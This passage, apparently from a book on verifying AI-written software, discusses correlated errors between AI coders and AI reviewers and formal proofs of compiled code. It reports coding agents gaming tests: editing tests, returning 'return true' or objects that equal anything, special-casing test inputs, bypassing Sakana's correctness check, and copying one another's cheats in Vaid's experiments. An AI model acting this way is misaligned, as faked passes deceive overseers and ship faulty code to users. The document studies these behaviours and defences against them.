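A team can keep attackers out of its builds and packages and still release a fault that its own agent made. Tests should catch such faults, but the agent often writes the tests as well, and another agent may review the result. In the login check described earlier, the agent wrote code that accepted an empty password for accounts that had none, and a test that required it to do so. The test passes because of a shared error, a mistake that appears both in the code and in the test or review that should have caught it.

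### How much a second check adds

Suppose a test suite and a reviewer each miss a fault with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². If their misses have correlation ρ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always miss the same faults, the probability is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each check misses 10% of faults (p = 0.1), both miss 1% of faults when their misses are independent and 5.5% when their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.5. In the correlated case, the second check catches less than half of the faults the first one missed, although it catches 90% of all faults.

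A much cruder check can work as well if it is independent. An independent check that misses 55% of all faults would also bring the total down to 5.5%. So a team that already has a good AI reviewer may gain more from a mediocre check of a different kind than from another good AI reviewer.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

People make shared errors too. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on each answer. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs. In a related design, two separately written programs controlled the Airbus A310's wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

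In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

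Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot about zero. A tester who also forgot the zero case would not have thought to test it. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

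Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may be partly responsible for shared mistakes, because compilers and tests remove the unusual ones and leave those that many people make. The same could happen with a coding agent that works until its own tests pass, since any faults that remain are ones those tests miss.

The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

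### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents, running a total of 23 models, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the versions failed independently.

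Using another language or another company's agent often did not change which inputs the programs failed on. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. They were meant to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest circle that would cover them.

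Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three. But one bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that most programs in the group make.

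Models also agree on wrong answers outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies.

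*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If ρ were 0.77 for the two checks above, they would both miss 7.9% of faults. Forecasting differs from code review, so this figure only illustrates how little a second check could add.

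Direct evidence about code review is scarce. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers share the errors of AI programmers unless they have a specification to check against. None of the papers it discusses measured shared errors when one model writes the code and another reviews it with only the code to go on.

### Tests written after faulty code

The evidence about tests is better. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written and had models write tests for them. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model started a new conversation and saw only the task description.

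Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. They discarded any program that failed more than half of the existing tests, and for each task they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest.

When the models saw the task description alongside the code, their tests caught only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone. The models seem to have treated the code as the definition of correct behaviour. For example, if a login check accepts an empty password, a model that sees the code may write a test to confirm that it does, while one that sees only "if and only if the password is right" has at least some chance of testing that the check rejects it.

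Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not solve the problem either. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests after seeing the code and 4,374 from the descriptions alone. The larger set caught fewer faults, although both sets ran about 97% of the lines. A reviewer who saw only the test counts and line coverage would have preferred the larger set.

Most of these models were small or old, and the programs were short, so current agents may catch more. But writing the tests first, in a separate conversation, takes almost no extra work.

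### StrongDM's software factory

In July 2025, three people at StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can use a company's systems, started a team with the rule that nobody would write code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that once the AI agents had tests to pass, they soon began taking shortcuts such as "return true", an instruction that returns "yes" whatever the input. In a login check, that would let everybody in and still pass any test that tried only correct passwords.

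The team therefore replaced many of its tests with scenarios, which describe from start to finish what a user wants to do. It often keeps these outside the codebase so that the agents writing the code cannot see or change them. A model can judge the results. The team uses a score called "satisfaction", the fraction of observed scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user, instead of pass or fail.

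The agents also built replicas of six outside services that StrongDM's software works with, including the login service Okta and the messaging service Slack. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the replicas and try out failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, makes a good case for the hidden scenarios. He compares them to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but very effective. The replicas also had an outside check. The agents built each replica from the service's public documentation and aimed to make it fully compatible with popular software that connects to the real service. The agents had not written that software, so it could expose some of their misunderstandings.

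But Willison was surprised to see anyone build security software from unreviewed AI code. McCarthy also recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI models for each engineer, and Willison would find the method far less interesting if it really added $20,000 a month in costs per engineer.

The satisfaction score is a poor guide to security. If 10,000 simulated people try to log in and one gets into somebody else's account, the score could still be 99.99%. A master password would not lower the score unless a scenario tried that password. McCarthy gives no figures for faults or security incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how well the method has worked.

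Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology both writes and judges the code. Kim and colleagues' results support this concern. When they used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

The article also raises concerns about accountability. If an access system fails because of a mistake that no person saw, the fault might lie with the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model, or the company that sold the product. A customer who asks how StrongDM made the software could get a truthful answer and still not know what to do with it, because no standard sets a minimum satisfaction score. Stanford Law School adds that suppliers still disclaim almost all liability, using the same contracts as when people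 read the code.

Suppliers disclaimed liability long before AI, but customers could once assume that somebody had looked at the code. When nobody has, a supplier could partly make up for it by naming a person who is accountable for each release, as Osmani recommends, and by telling customers which checks did not depend on a model.

### Passing the test without doing the job

"Return true" is a simple case of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents do this. They changed the tests in ordinary programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, a description might imply that the answer is 2 while a test requires 3. They told the agents to follow the description and to stop if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

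On tasks from large, real projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On small, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, it cheated 2.9% of the time.

The agents cheated in several ways. Some edited the tests. Others created an object that counted as equal to anything, counted how often a test had called a function so that they could change the answer, or recognised the test's input and returned the expected output. In each case, someone who saw only the test results would have seen a pass.

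Small changes to the set-up made a large difference for some models.

| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Small problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | o3 | Small problems | Over 85% | 33% |
| An option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5 | Large projects | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and call for a person | o3 | Large projects | 49% | 12% |

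The option to call for a person had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only did less harm to ordinary work but prevented only the cheating that relied on editing them. AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on small problems but only 42 to 65% on large projects, where people would most need help.

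These are 2025 models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported a similar test in which agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. The tasks differed, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

This has also happened outside benchmarks of cheating. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that wrote code for graphics processors, and claimed speedups as high as 10 to 100 times over standard versions. The programs had passed Sakana's automatic evaluation, but an outside user who examined some of them noticed that the system had found a way to avoid the correctness check, according to Import AI (2025). After outside analysts failed to confirm the speedups, the company admitted that the system had done this, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100×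 Performance Gains* (2025).

Sakana's researchers later examined the tasks themselves in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025). They found that their newer system made programs 3.13 times faster on average, but only 1.49 times faster when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some programs had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The researchers then built a benchmark that tests each program with several kinds of input, so code written for one particular case is less likely to pass.

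The physical limits of hardware can provide another check. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), researchers estimated the shortest time in which the hardware could do each job, and flagged any program that ran more than 10% faster than that. A program cannot do the whole job faster than the hardware allows, however convincing its code looks to an AI reviewer. A model drafted the original estimates, so the researchers cross-checked them with a separate tool. They also needed other checks, because a program that skips half its work may still take longer than the physical minimum.

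### Cheating that spreads

Researchers working on graphics processors also noticed that an agent that had exploited a flaw tended to use the same exploit in later attempts. Vaid tested whether agents also repeat one another's exploits, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test. It could submit honest code that failed the test, report the test, or break the rules by writing code to pass it.

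In one experiment, agents worked in teams and could see what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents who saw that a teammate had got work accepted by cheating, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests led 33% to cheat in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work.

Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats still copied the idea. Rejected code can show other agents how to pass the test, so a team may need to remove it from the shared record instead of just labeling it "rejected".

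Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 30% were cheating, but only 12% were when honest agents had posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings worked much less well when the system had already accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents cheating even after a warning.

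The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one good result does not show that a model is safe in every set-up.

Some evidence suggested that cheating carries over from one problem to the next. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting each task with a new agent is therefore a simple precaution. In the large networks, however, no agents cheated on the second problem.

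Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a faulty test, so these rates do not measure how common the problem is in real teams. The results still show why testing one agent at a time may not be enough, since a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat often once an automatic check has accepted someone else's cheat.

### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers also find many real faults, including some that people miss. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in each change, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. Only a person can approve a change.

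Anthropic uses the review system on nearly every change to its own code. The share of changes that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the system found that a one-line change would have broken a service's logins. The engineer later said they would not have noticed the problem.

The figure of less than 1% does not measure how many faults the system misses. If a program has 100 faults and a reviewer reports 33 of them and nothing else, none of its findings are incorrect, but it has missed 67.

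Anthropic's test, mentioned earlier, is a better guide to what gets through. It found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These bugs are a hard set because they had all got past the engineers and the existing checks. Catching a third of them would have prevented a lot of trouble. Osmani suspects the others are hard to find because code that fails in use often looks fine in the list of changed lines.

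The test also has two limits that matter for teams who no longer read code. It included only bugs that caused an incident, so it missed faults that nobody had noticed, such as a slow leak of passwords. Anthropic also says its engineers wrote the affected code. Their mistakes may differ from Claude's, and Claude may be worse at finding faults in its own code.

### Making the checks more independent

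The source of the expected answers probably matters more than the number of tests. A person can write acceptance criteria without reading any code. For the login check, one criterion might be "an account with no password refuses every attempt". A test of that criterion would expose the agent's mistake about empty passwords, even if the agent had written a hundred tests based on the same mistake.

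Different people also make the same mistakes, as the 1986 experiment showed, but their mistakes may vary more than those of models. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites a 2025 study of test writing in which models' errors clustered tightly while human errors were widely spread. People's time may be best spent deciding what the software should do in unusual cases, leaving agents to turn those decisions into tests.

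Hidden tests also help, but they become less independent each time an agent learns from them. If the agent gets a detailed report after every failure and unlimited retries, it can gradually fit its code to the tests. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, although those agents could see the tests. A team could keep some scenarios for a final check and replace any whose details it has revealed to the agent.

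Using a different company's model as the reviewer is worthwhile but may not add much independence. Kim and colleagues found that, on the questions where models shared 60% of their wrong answers, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. The second model should at least start from the specification, without seeing the first model's explanation of why its code is right.

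Tools that do not depend on a model are more likely to have different blind spots. A memory checker doesn't rely on the agent's understanding of the task, so it can't repeat the agent's misunderstanding. The same is true of the tools described earlier that check compiled code for timing leaks. However, each tool covers only one kind of fault. The agent also must not be able to turn the tools off or change their settings.

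A team can estimate how much its checks overlap by planting known faults in a copy of the program. Suppose it plants 100 faults, the tests miss ten and the AI reviewer misses ten. If the two checks were independent, they would both miss about one fault. If they both miss the same five, ρ is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.44. People who know the business should choose some of the faults, as they should with the deliberately wrong programs used to test a specification.

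## Proofs that reach from the specification down to machine code

A machine-checked proof can rule out a whole class of faults, but only in the program it covers. If it covers only source code, the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the machine code that the compiler produces and the computer runs.

Refinement can carry the guarantee down because it is transitive. If

Beh(binary) ⊆ Beh(source) and Beh(source) ⊆ S,

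then

Beh(binary) ⊆ S.

The specification doesn't permit the login check to admit a wrong password. A proof has shown that the source code does only what the specification permits, and compilation added no behaviours, so the compiled check can't admit a wrong password either.

The two proofs must use the same meaning for the source code. Suppose the login check counts failed guesses in a C variable that can hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647. Someone verifying the source might assume that a count going past that limit jumps to a negative number. But the C standard leaves the result undefined, and a proof about the compiler may rely on that. Both proofs could be valid, yet together they would guarantee nothing once the count went past the limit. Researchers avoid this by defining the source language once, inside a proof assistant, and using that definition in both proofs.

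### What CompCert guarantees

CompCert, the C compiler that did so well in Csmith's tests, provides the link between source and machine code. Write comp(p) for the assembly code that it makes from a C program p. Its main theorem is:

If comp(p) = c and p has no undefined behaviour, then Beh(c) ⊆ Beh(p).

A behaviour here is a run's inputs and outputs, in order, and whether the run finishes. CompCert may also fail to compile a program, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

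CompCert translates a program in many small steps, and Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved most of them correct separately. For each of these, they defined when a state of the old program matches a state of the new one. They then showed that whenever the old program moves to another state, the new one can move to a matching state with the same outputs. This proves that the new program can do whatever the old one did, whereas refinement requires that it do nothing else. The proof is still enough because the assembly code has only one possible behaviour for any given inputs, so if it can do what the source did, it can't do anything else.

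The condition about undefined behaviour matters in practice. The attack on Linux's tun driver relied on undefined behaviour, so CompCert's theorem would not have covered those runs of the driver either. Whoever verifies the source therefore has to prove that undefined behaviour never occurs.

AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) report 22 theorems about parts of the XZ Utils decompression code, which is written in a subset of C that CompCert uses. Work on one function, lzma_decode, took 1,595 agent sessions, while people kept control of the specifications. The verification also exposed undefined behaviour in a case where the decoder receives no input. The proofs would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because the attackers added it during the build and the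 theorems are about the source code.

CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The amount of proof work made CompCert a rare achievement for a long time. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The agents had a finished proof to work from, so this doesn't show how long a new verified compiler would take.

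zkSecurity suggests verifying C code and then using CompCert to compile it to RISC-V, an open instruction set. CompCert's proof stops at assembly code, so an ordinary assembler and linker still have to produce the final file. The alternative is to prove properties of the machine-level code directly. zkSecurity's example is a routine that adds two 256-bit numbers. Its specification requires the sum to be correct and the stack pointer to move by 32 bytes, because one number replaces two on the stack. The proof takes about 20 lines of Lean.

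### Proving the translator or checking its work

CompCert's developers proved a statement about every program their compiler accepts. Translation validation, the approach behind tools such as Alive2, proves a statement about one program and its translation. The check has to run on each translation, and it may reject a correct one because it can't find a proof.

The approaches also combine. Suppose a small program, check(p, c), answers "yes" or "no", and somebody proves once that

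check(p, c) = yes ⇒ Beh(c) ⊆ Beh(p).

Then nobody needs to trust whatever produced c. CompCert uses this method to choose which values to keep in the processor's registers. An unproved routine generates an arrangement, and a proved one accepts or rejects it.

Checking each translation suits AI models well. For *lf-lean*, the company Theorem, which develops formal verification tools, had models translate 1,276 items from Rocq into Lean. A tool generated the definition of a correct translation for each item, so nobody had to write it. Theorem estimates that people would have needed three months for the translation and two and a half years for the verification. The method requires an original with an exact meaning, so it wouldn't work for an English request for a login page.

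### Code that comes with its own proof

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applies the same idea to programs from strangers. It works as follows:

1. The user publishes a safety policy, such as "the program may read only this part of memory".
2. The producer sends machine code and a proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The user's own software works out from the code and the policy exactly what the proof has to show, so the producer can't substitute an easier statement.
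4. A small checker examines the proof, and the program runs only if the proof is valid.

The user doesn't need to know who wrote the code or which compiler they used. If someone alters the code before it reaches the user, the old proof will normally fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code obeys the policy too. In an early experiment with small programs that filter network traffic, Necula and Peter Lee found that checking took one to three milliseconds per program, after which the programs ran at full speed.

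A compiler can automatically write proofs for a simple policy about memory, but proving that a login check admits only the right people used to require an expert. Kleppmann (2025), like de Moura, would have AI models write such proofs. *Prediction* argues that with a proof checker, "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". This makes a coding agent much like Necula's untrusted producer. The final check in Djinnlang follows the same principle, as does most of the work in the rest of this section.

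A proof of this kind is about what the program does, unlike the provenance records on TanStack's packages, and it remains true wherever the program came from.

### The chains that people built by hand

The best-known hand-built chain of proofs is for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. That proof reached only the C source code. In 2013, Thomas Sewell and colleagues extended it to the binary by checking GCC's translation of each verified function, mostly with automatic solvers. Neither the original proof nor the extension covered the kernel's hand-written assembly code.

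CakeML is a compiler for a version of the programming language ML. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant, which gave them machine code for the compiler and a proof that this machine code was correct. They didn't need an existing compiler to build it, so an attacker repeating Thompson's trick would have to compromise the proof assistant instead.

In 2021, Andres Erbsen and colleagues published a proof that included the processor. It covered a small device that switches a light on or off when it receives the right network message. They represented the application, device drivers, compiler and a RISC-V processor in Rocq and proved one theorem about the whole system. They were mainly concerned with the boundaries between layers, where two teams can each do correct work under slightly different assumptions. The result is perhaps the most complete of the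 three, but it also shows how little software one group of experts could cover this way.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, and Claude wrote the proofs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, meaning it runs the software on huge numbers of strange inputs and watches for crashes.

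Every fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that takes some bytes and passes them to the library. It can run on any input, and this makes it easy to turn into a theorem. Write b for the compiled test program and ok(b, x) for "b exits normally on input x". A fuzzer checks ok(b, x) for the inputs it happens to try. Claude had to prove that

∀x. size(x) < 64 MB ⇒ ok(b, x).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failures of assertions (checks that programmers write into a program). The 239 entry points average about two per library. A function that none of them calls has no guarantee.

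A proof covers every possible input, which is far more than testing can try. There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ inputs of under 64 MB. If a program crashes only when it reads one particular sequence of eight printable characters, a fuzzer guessing a million sequences a second could take 210 years to try them all. Real fuzzers are more efficient because they track which parts of the program run and adjust their inputs, but they still miss some faults for years. A valid proof that the program never crashes rules out every such input.

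This also makes failed proofs useful. If Claude can't prove that a piece of code stays within its memory, there may be an input that makes the code go outside it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs write beyond the memory set aside for them. Where a bug could crash the test, the theorem can be true only of the repaired version. Users of the older version benefit once they install the fix.

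### Why the proofs are about machine code

Anthropic and Theorem chose to prove properties of compiled RISC-V programs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives two good reasons to work at this level: nobody has to assume that the compiler is correct, and one description of the processor replaces a separate description of every programming language. This shortens the formal chain, because Beh(binary) ⊆ S can be proved directly.

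Verifying the compiled program avoids some of the failures described earlier. If GCC deletes a safety check, the check is missing from the program Claude has to verify, and the proof fails if its absence makes a crash possible. If an intruder on the build server adds code that can corrupt memory, the proof of the resulting file fails too.

By contrast, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports proofs about source code. Agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. At three dollars a line, a 200-line login check would cost $600, which many companies could afford. But Schneider and colleagues found timing leaks in compiled versions of a library whose source had been proved free of them, so a proof about source code doesn't guarantee how the compiled program behaves.

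Proofs about machine code are very long. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody is going to read proofs this long, and nobody needs to, provided the checker is sound and the theorem is the one people wanted.

RISC-V is simpler to describe than the x86 processors in most PCs, but Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. Most also link them to the standard library glibc when the program starts, whereas the proofs cover programs with a simpler library, musl, built in. The x86 version is compiled from the same source, so the repairs help there too. But Claude proved nothing about the source itself, and a proof about one compiled version doesn't carry over to another.

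The proofs also don't cover multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at program startup, or processors that don't work as specified. This gap is modest for many libraries but large for a web server that handles hundreds of customers at once.

### What a no-crash theorem leaves out

A proof that a program never crashes rules out one important kind of failure, but no others. A login check that accepts a master password, or even one that admits everybody, still satisfies the theorem because it exits normally.

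But the same method can prove more if the test asks for more, because a failed assertion counts as a failure. Someone could write this entry point for the login check:

```
account, typed = split(input)
if typed != right_password(account):
    assert login(account, typed) == "out"
```

Running this as an ordinary fuzz test would almost never reveal a master password, but stated as a theorem about every input, it would be false if one existed. Whoever writes the theorem needs to know what the login check is for but doesn't have to read its code. This may be the project's most useful idea for intent-level review, since many teams already have tests that an agent could generalise into theorems.

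Anthropic's project also included some proofs that programs produce correct results. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, with a proof that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves.

That description could have been wrong, so the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, the usual Python interpreter, according to OpenNET. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The disagreements, about 850 if the total was exactly 1.7 million, were known edge cases.

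### AlphaProof Code and Signal

The messaging app Signal uses a protocol meant to ensure that only the people in a conversation can read it. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that AlphaProof Code, Google DeepMind's system of AI agents, had verified the protocol's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions.

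Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs about the source code of a newer part of Signal's protocol, which protects messages against future quantum computers. Those proofs mostly concern whether the code follows its own rules and avoids stopping with an error. Cryspen thought verifying all of Signal's code was "still some distance away".

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the theorem shows that the compiled code of a small test program keeps selected security guarantees of the Signal protocol's design. The program uses part of Signal's library to set up sessions between two people and exchange messages. The theorem does not cover group chats, the rest of the library or the app on a user's phone.

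This is a stronger result than the absence of crashes. A programmer implementing a sound protocol can make it useless by mistake, for example by accepting a message without checking who sent it, and the program will still run normally. To rule out such mistakes, the theorem has to describe what an attacker should be unable to do.

Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that the work took four weeks, whereas similar tasks had taken teams of experts years. People decided what the agents should prove, and Signal's staff commented on the method. Reports of the length differ: Kohli and Chaudhuri give more than three million lines of Lean, Schock more than six million, and EconoTimes about 6.5 million. Kohli and Chaudhuri's figure is DeepMind's own and the safest to use, as a minimum.

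People had to review only about 1% of the code, which is a very good ratio. But if the 1% is of all three million lines of Lean code, they still had 30,000 lines to read. A mistake in those lines could make the rest worthless.

DeepMind also tested whether the system could tell secure code from insecure code. It reintroduced two bugs that Signal had already fixed into a separate copy. In both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. Such a proof is much more informative than a failed attempt to prove the copy secure, which might only mean that the proof was difficult. But two bugs are a small sample. A system that missed half of such bugs would still catch both a quarter of the time.

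### An operating system on eight cores

The libraries and the Signal program both run on an operating system, and their proofs assume that it works correctly. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify an operating system called xv6, a small version of Unix that students use to learn how kernels work. It runs on eight processor cores at once, so the proof has to cover the concurrency that the library proofs leave out. Zeldovich also worked on Anthropic's project.

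The main theorem concerns what appears on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system may respond only with "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as a message that the command failed to start. This must hold however the eight cores interleave their work, and even if the power fails and the machine restarts. Files the user has saved must still be there after the restart.

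The theorem covers most of the kernel because so much has to go right for those two words to appear. One overwritten page of memory or one badly timed interrupt could change the output. The kernel also has to protect itself from unverified programs. If a user runs one inside the system's sandbox, it may print anything, but it can't corrupt the kernel, and the next restart has to go normally.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved this about the exact file that the build produces, so the proof holds even if the compiler or linker has bugs. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of source code, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 180 per instruction, over five times the figure for the library proofs. Part of the difference probably comes from concurrency and from proving what the system outputs. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method,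 and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official description of the RISC-V processor.

The agents wrote the proofs, but the two researchers had to lay out the plan and help design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions were about three times as long as their paper.

The theorem limits what the system may do but doesn't require it to do anything, so a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that it is easy to run xv6 and see that it responds. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets. That would be a serious omission on a computer that ran both the login check and a stranger's program.

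### Towards the computers that people use

The security company Zellic is trying to prove similar things about x86 programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows why Anthropic did not begin with x86. A plain C program that uses glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own first line as one that uses musl on RISC-V. The string comparison function in that startup code has 14 instructions and four branches in musl, but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the glibc version for Zellic's processor.

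Zellic and its partner V12 started in mid-September 2026 and published a proof at the end of October. It covers a small program's whole run, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way, but it allows a crash during glibc's startup. It also assumes one particular model of processor and that requests for memory always succeed. These are heavy restrictions, but after only six weeks the project is already much closer to the computers that most companies use.

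Agents have also helped extend the chain of proofs down to the processor's design. Modern processors run instructions out of order to save time, but their official descriptions let programmers think of them as running in order. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) proves that one such design, with any number of cores, behaves only in ways its description allows. Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proof, and people approved every change to the agreed design or specification. For one extension, people checked about 500 lines of definitions by hand against the originals.

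If a proof about a program uses the same description of the processor, the two join in the usual way:

Beh(chip running the binary) ⊆ Beh(binary) ⊆ S.

Even this wouldn't exclude leaks through the cache, such as Spectre.

### Which of the login failures a proof would remove

Keles thinks people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved. The table uses the login check to show why, comparing two theorems about its compiled code on each of the five ways the check could pass review and still be unsafe.

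| Failure | "It never crashes" | "It lets the user in if and only if the password is right" |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on wrong guesses | Still possible | Still possible |
| Response time reveals the password | Still possible | Still possible |
| Intruder on the build server adds a master password | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Password library sends copies to a stranger | Still possible | Still possible, unless the specification also limits what the program sends |
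| Agent accepts empty passwords and tests for it | Still possible | Ruled out, if the specification treats an empty password as wrong |

The no-crash theorem removes memory errors, which attackers have long used to take over programs, but it removes none of the five. It may still be the most valuable theorem available for a library that reads files from strangers. A company that wants to keep intruders out of its customers' accounts needs the other theorem, and should first add the limit on guesses to the specification.

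The company also has to check the proof against the exact file it installs. In the SolarWinds attack, a proof about the intended file would not have protected customers, but each customer could have exposed the backdoor by checking a proof against the delivered file, if the theorem ruled out what the backdoor did.

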